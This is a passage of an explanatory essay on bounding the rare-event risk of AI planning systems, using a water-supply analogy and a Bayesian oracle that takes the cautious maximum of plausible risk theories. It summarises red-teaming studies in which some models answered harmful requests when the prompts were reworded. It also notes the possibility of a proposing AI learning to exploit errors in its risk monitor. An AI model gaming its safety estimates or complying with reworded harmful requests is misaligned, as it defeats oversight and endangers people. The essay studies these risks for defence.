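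One experiment used a prompt asking a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With about 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which showed only that their probability was below about 5%. The new method proved that it was at least about four in 10 million. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

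For the city, each loophole discovered likewise raises the lower bound on P(L) by that plan's base probability. This can show that the system is too dangerous to use, but not that it is safe, because the undiscovered loopholes could have any amount of probability. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly says that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly for those that cause catastrophic behaviour.

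### Every method needs a test for the harm

| Work | Rare event | How the researchers recognized it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A chosen token | Comparing the output with that token |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, flattering or invented answers | Language models acting as judges |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Compliance with a harmful request | GPT-5.4-mini with a scoring guide |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Forbidden content | Mostly a list of forbidden terms |

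Engineers have no such test for an unmodeled harm. If they had one that the verifier could apply to the world model, they would add it to the specification, and the harm would no longer be unmodeled. Importance sampling also requires a planner that drains wells more often than the original, and the engineers would be unlikely to build one unless they had already thought of the wells.

Some tests are still useful because they are too slow or expensive to run on every plan, or work only after the fact. The fuller tests in the programming experiments are an example. A hydrologist asked to look for any problem might also notice one that nobody had listed.

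But the hydrologist will miss some loopholes in an open-ended review. If she recognizes a share d of them, finding none in n verified plans limits the risk to about 3/(d × n). With d at one half, the limit is 6/n, and with d at 1%, it is 300/n. If d is zero, clean reviews set no limit, however many there are. The engineers could estimate d by slipping known draining plans into the pile, but they still wouldn't know how often the hydrologist would recognize a harm that nobody has thought of.

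### Bounding the risk when the constraint is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial answer. It describes a system that doesn't need a written safety constraint and instead uses many theories of the world. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A theory starts with a *prior*, its plausibility before any evidence, and becomes more or less plausible depending on how well it predicts the data.

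Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The average of the members' risk estimates may be too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, but it may be far too high if some members hold implausible theories. As a compromise, Bengio and colleagues propose taking the highest estimate among the theories that are still reasonably plausible.

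Suppose the city's system has three theories about the ground beneath the city:

| Theory | Plausibility after the evidence | Risk that a plan drains the wells |
|---|---|---|
| An unbroken clay layer protects the wells | 90% | 0.01% |
| The clay layer leaks | 9% | 20% |
| There is no clay layer | 1% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is about 2.7%. For the cautious estimate, the system ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 5%, the system keeps the first two theories and the estimate is 20%. With α at 0.5%, it keeps all three and the estimate is 90%.

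The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at every step, and the cautious estimate is never too low. With δ at 5% and α at 0.5%, the true theory's prior must be above 10%. If its prior is one in a million, α has to be below five in 100 million, and the list may then include so many alarming theories that the system rejects nearly everything.

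Unlike a measurement of P(L)/P(S), this bound covers every possible action at every step, so drawing again after a rejection can't weaken it. If the system acts only when the cautious estimate is below 1%, each action has at most a 1% risk, apart from the δ chance that the guarantee fails, and this limit isn't multiplied by 1/P(S).

It can even help when a requirement is missing. Suppose two theories make the same predictions, but only the first includes dry wells next door as a harm. Evidence about pumps and pipes can't separate the two, so their relative probability doesn't change. If the first theory began with a reasonable prior, it stays on the list and the system rejects plans that would drain the wells.

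All this assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start. If every theory ignores the neighbours' wells, the system will wrongly report a low risk. Bengio and colleagues also assume a source of data about harm, and leave building it to future work. Such a source can fail. If the city loses the neighbours' complaints, for example, the evidence will favour a theory on which only recorded harm counts. A low α keeps both theories on the list until the first such failure, so a system that treats tampering with the records as harmful could at least avoid causing that failure itself.

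The paper tests the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. With a low α, the system rejected almost every action, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it often caused explosions. For values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a system that used the average risk. The system chose among 1,024 possible descriptions of the payouts, and the true one was always included, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is missing.

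A real system would also have to approximate the plausibilities, probably with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop the AI that proposes actions from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Such errors would also be loopholes that rejection sampling would amplify.

### What a long record can support

A long record of people acting in the same way can support a bound on P(L) without a test written in advance. Nobody has to define dry wells as a harm beforehand if the neighbours would have complained. If engineers have run 2,600 weekly plans over 50 years and no serious harm has come to light, then P(H), the base probability of an unmodeled harm, is below about 0.12%. P(L) can't exceed P(H), so at P(S) = 2% the residual risk is below about 5.8%. If 100 similar cities have equally clean records, the limit on residual risk falls to about 0.058%.

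The calculation is valid only if the system's base distribution matches what those engineers did and if any harm would have shown by now. The second condition is doubtful for a water table that falls slowly over decades.

The weeks must also be independent enough to count separately. If the 50 years included five droughts, the record holds only five trials of pumping through a drought. Five droughts without harm are consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to a 45% risk of harm in the next one.

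When circumstances change, the record supports a weaker limit on the risk, and we can sometimes calculate how much weaker. If no combination of plan and conditions is more than k times as likely now as it was in the record, the limit rises by at most a factor of k. The reasoning is the same as for 1/P(S). Suppose droughts made up 10% of the weeks in the 100 cities' records and will make up half from now on, while the engineers plan for each kind of week as before. Then k is 5, and the limit rises from 0.058% to 0.29%. For conditions that never occurred in the record, no finite k exists, so the record gives no limit.

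Trained models may be more sensitive to new circumstances than the people they imitate. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully with the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. An engineer would probably draw up much the same plan however the city phrased its request, but a model that imitates engineers might not, so their record might not apply to it.

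Angell and colleagues could still use a sample of tested requests to predict the worst risk among unseen ones. But they split a single collection at random, so the unseen requests were of the same kind as the tested ones.

Widespread use of the system can create new circumstances. In the past, cities that share an aquifer may have pumped hard in different weeks because their engineers made separate decisions. If they all adopt the same planning system, they may start pumping hard in the same weeks. Each city's plans could look like those in its own record, but the record wouldn't contain a week in which all the cities pumped hard together.
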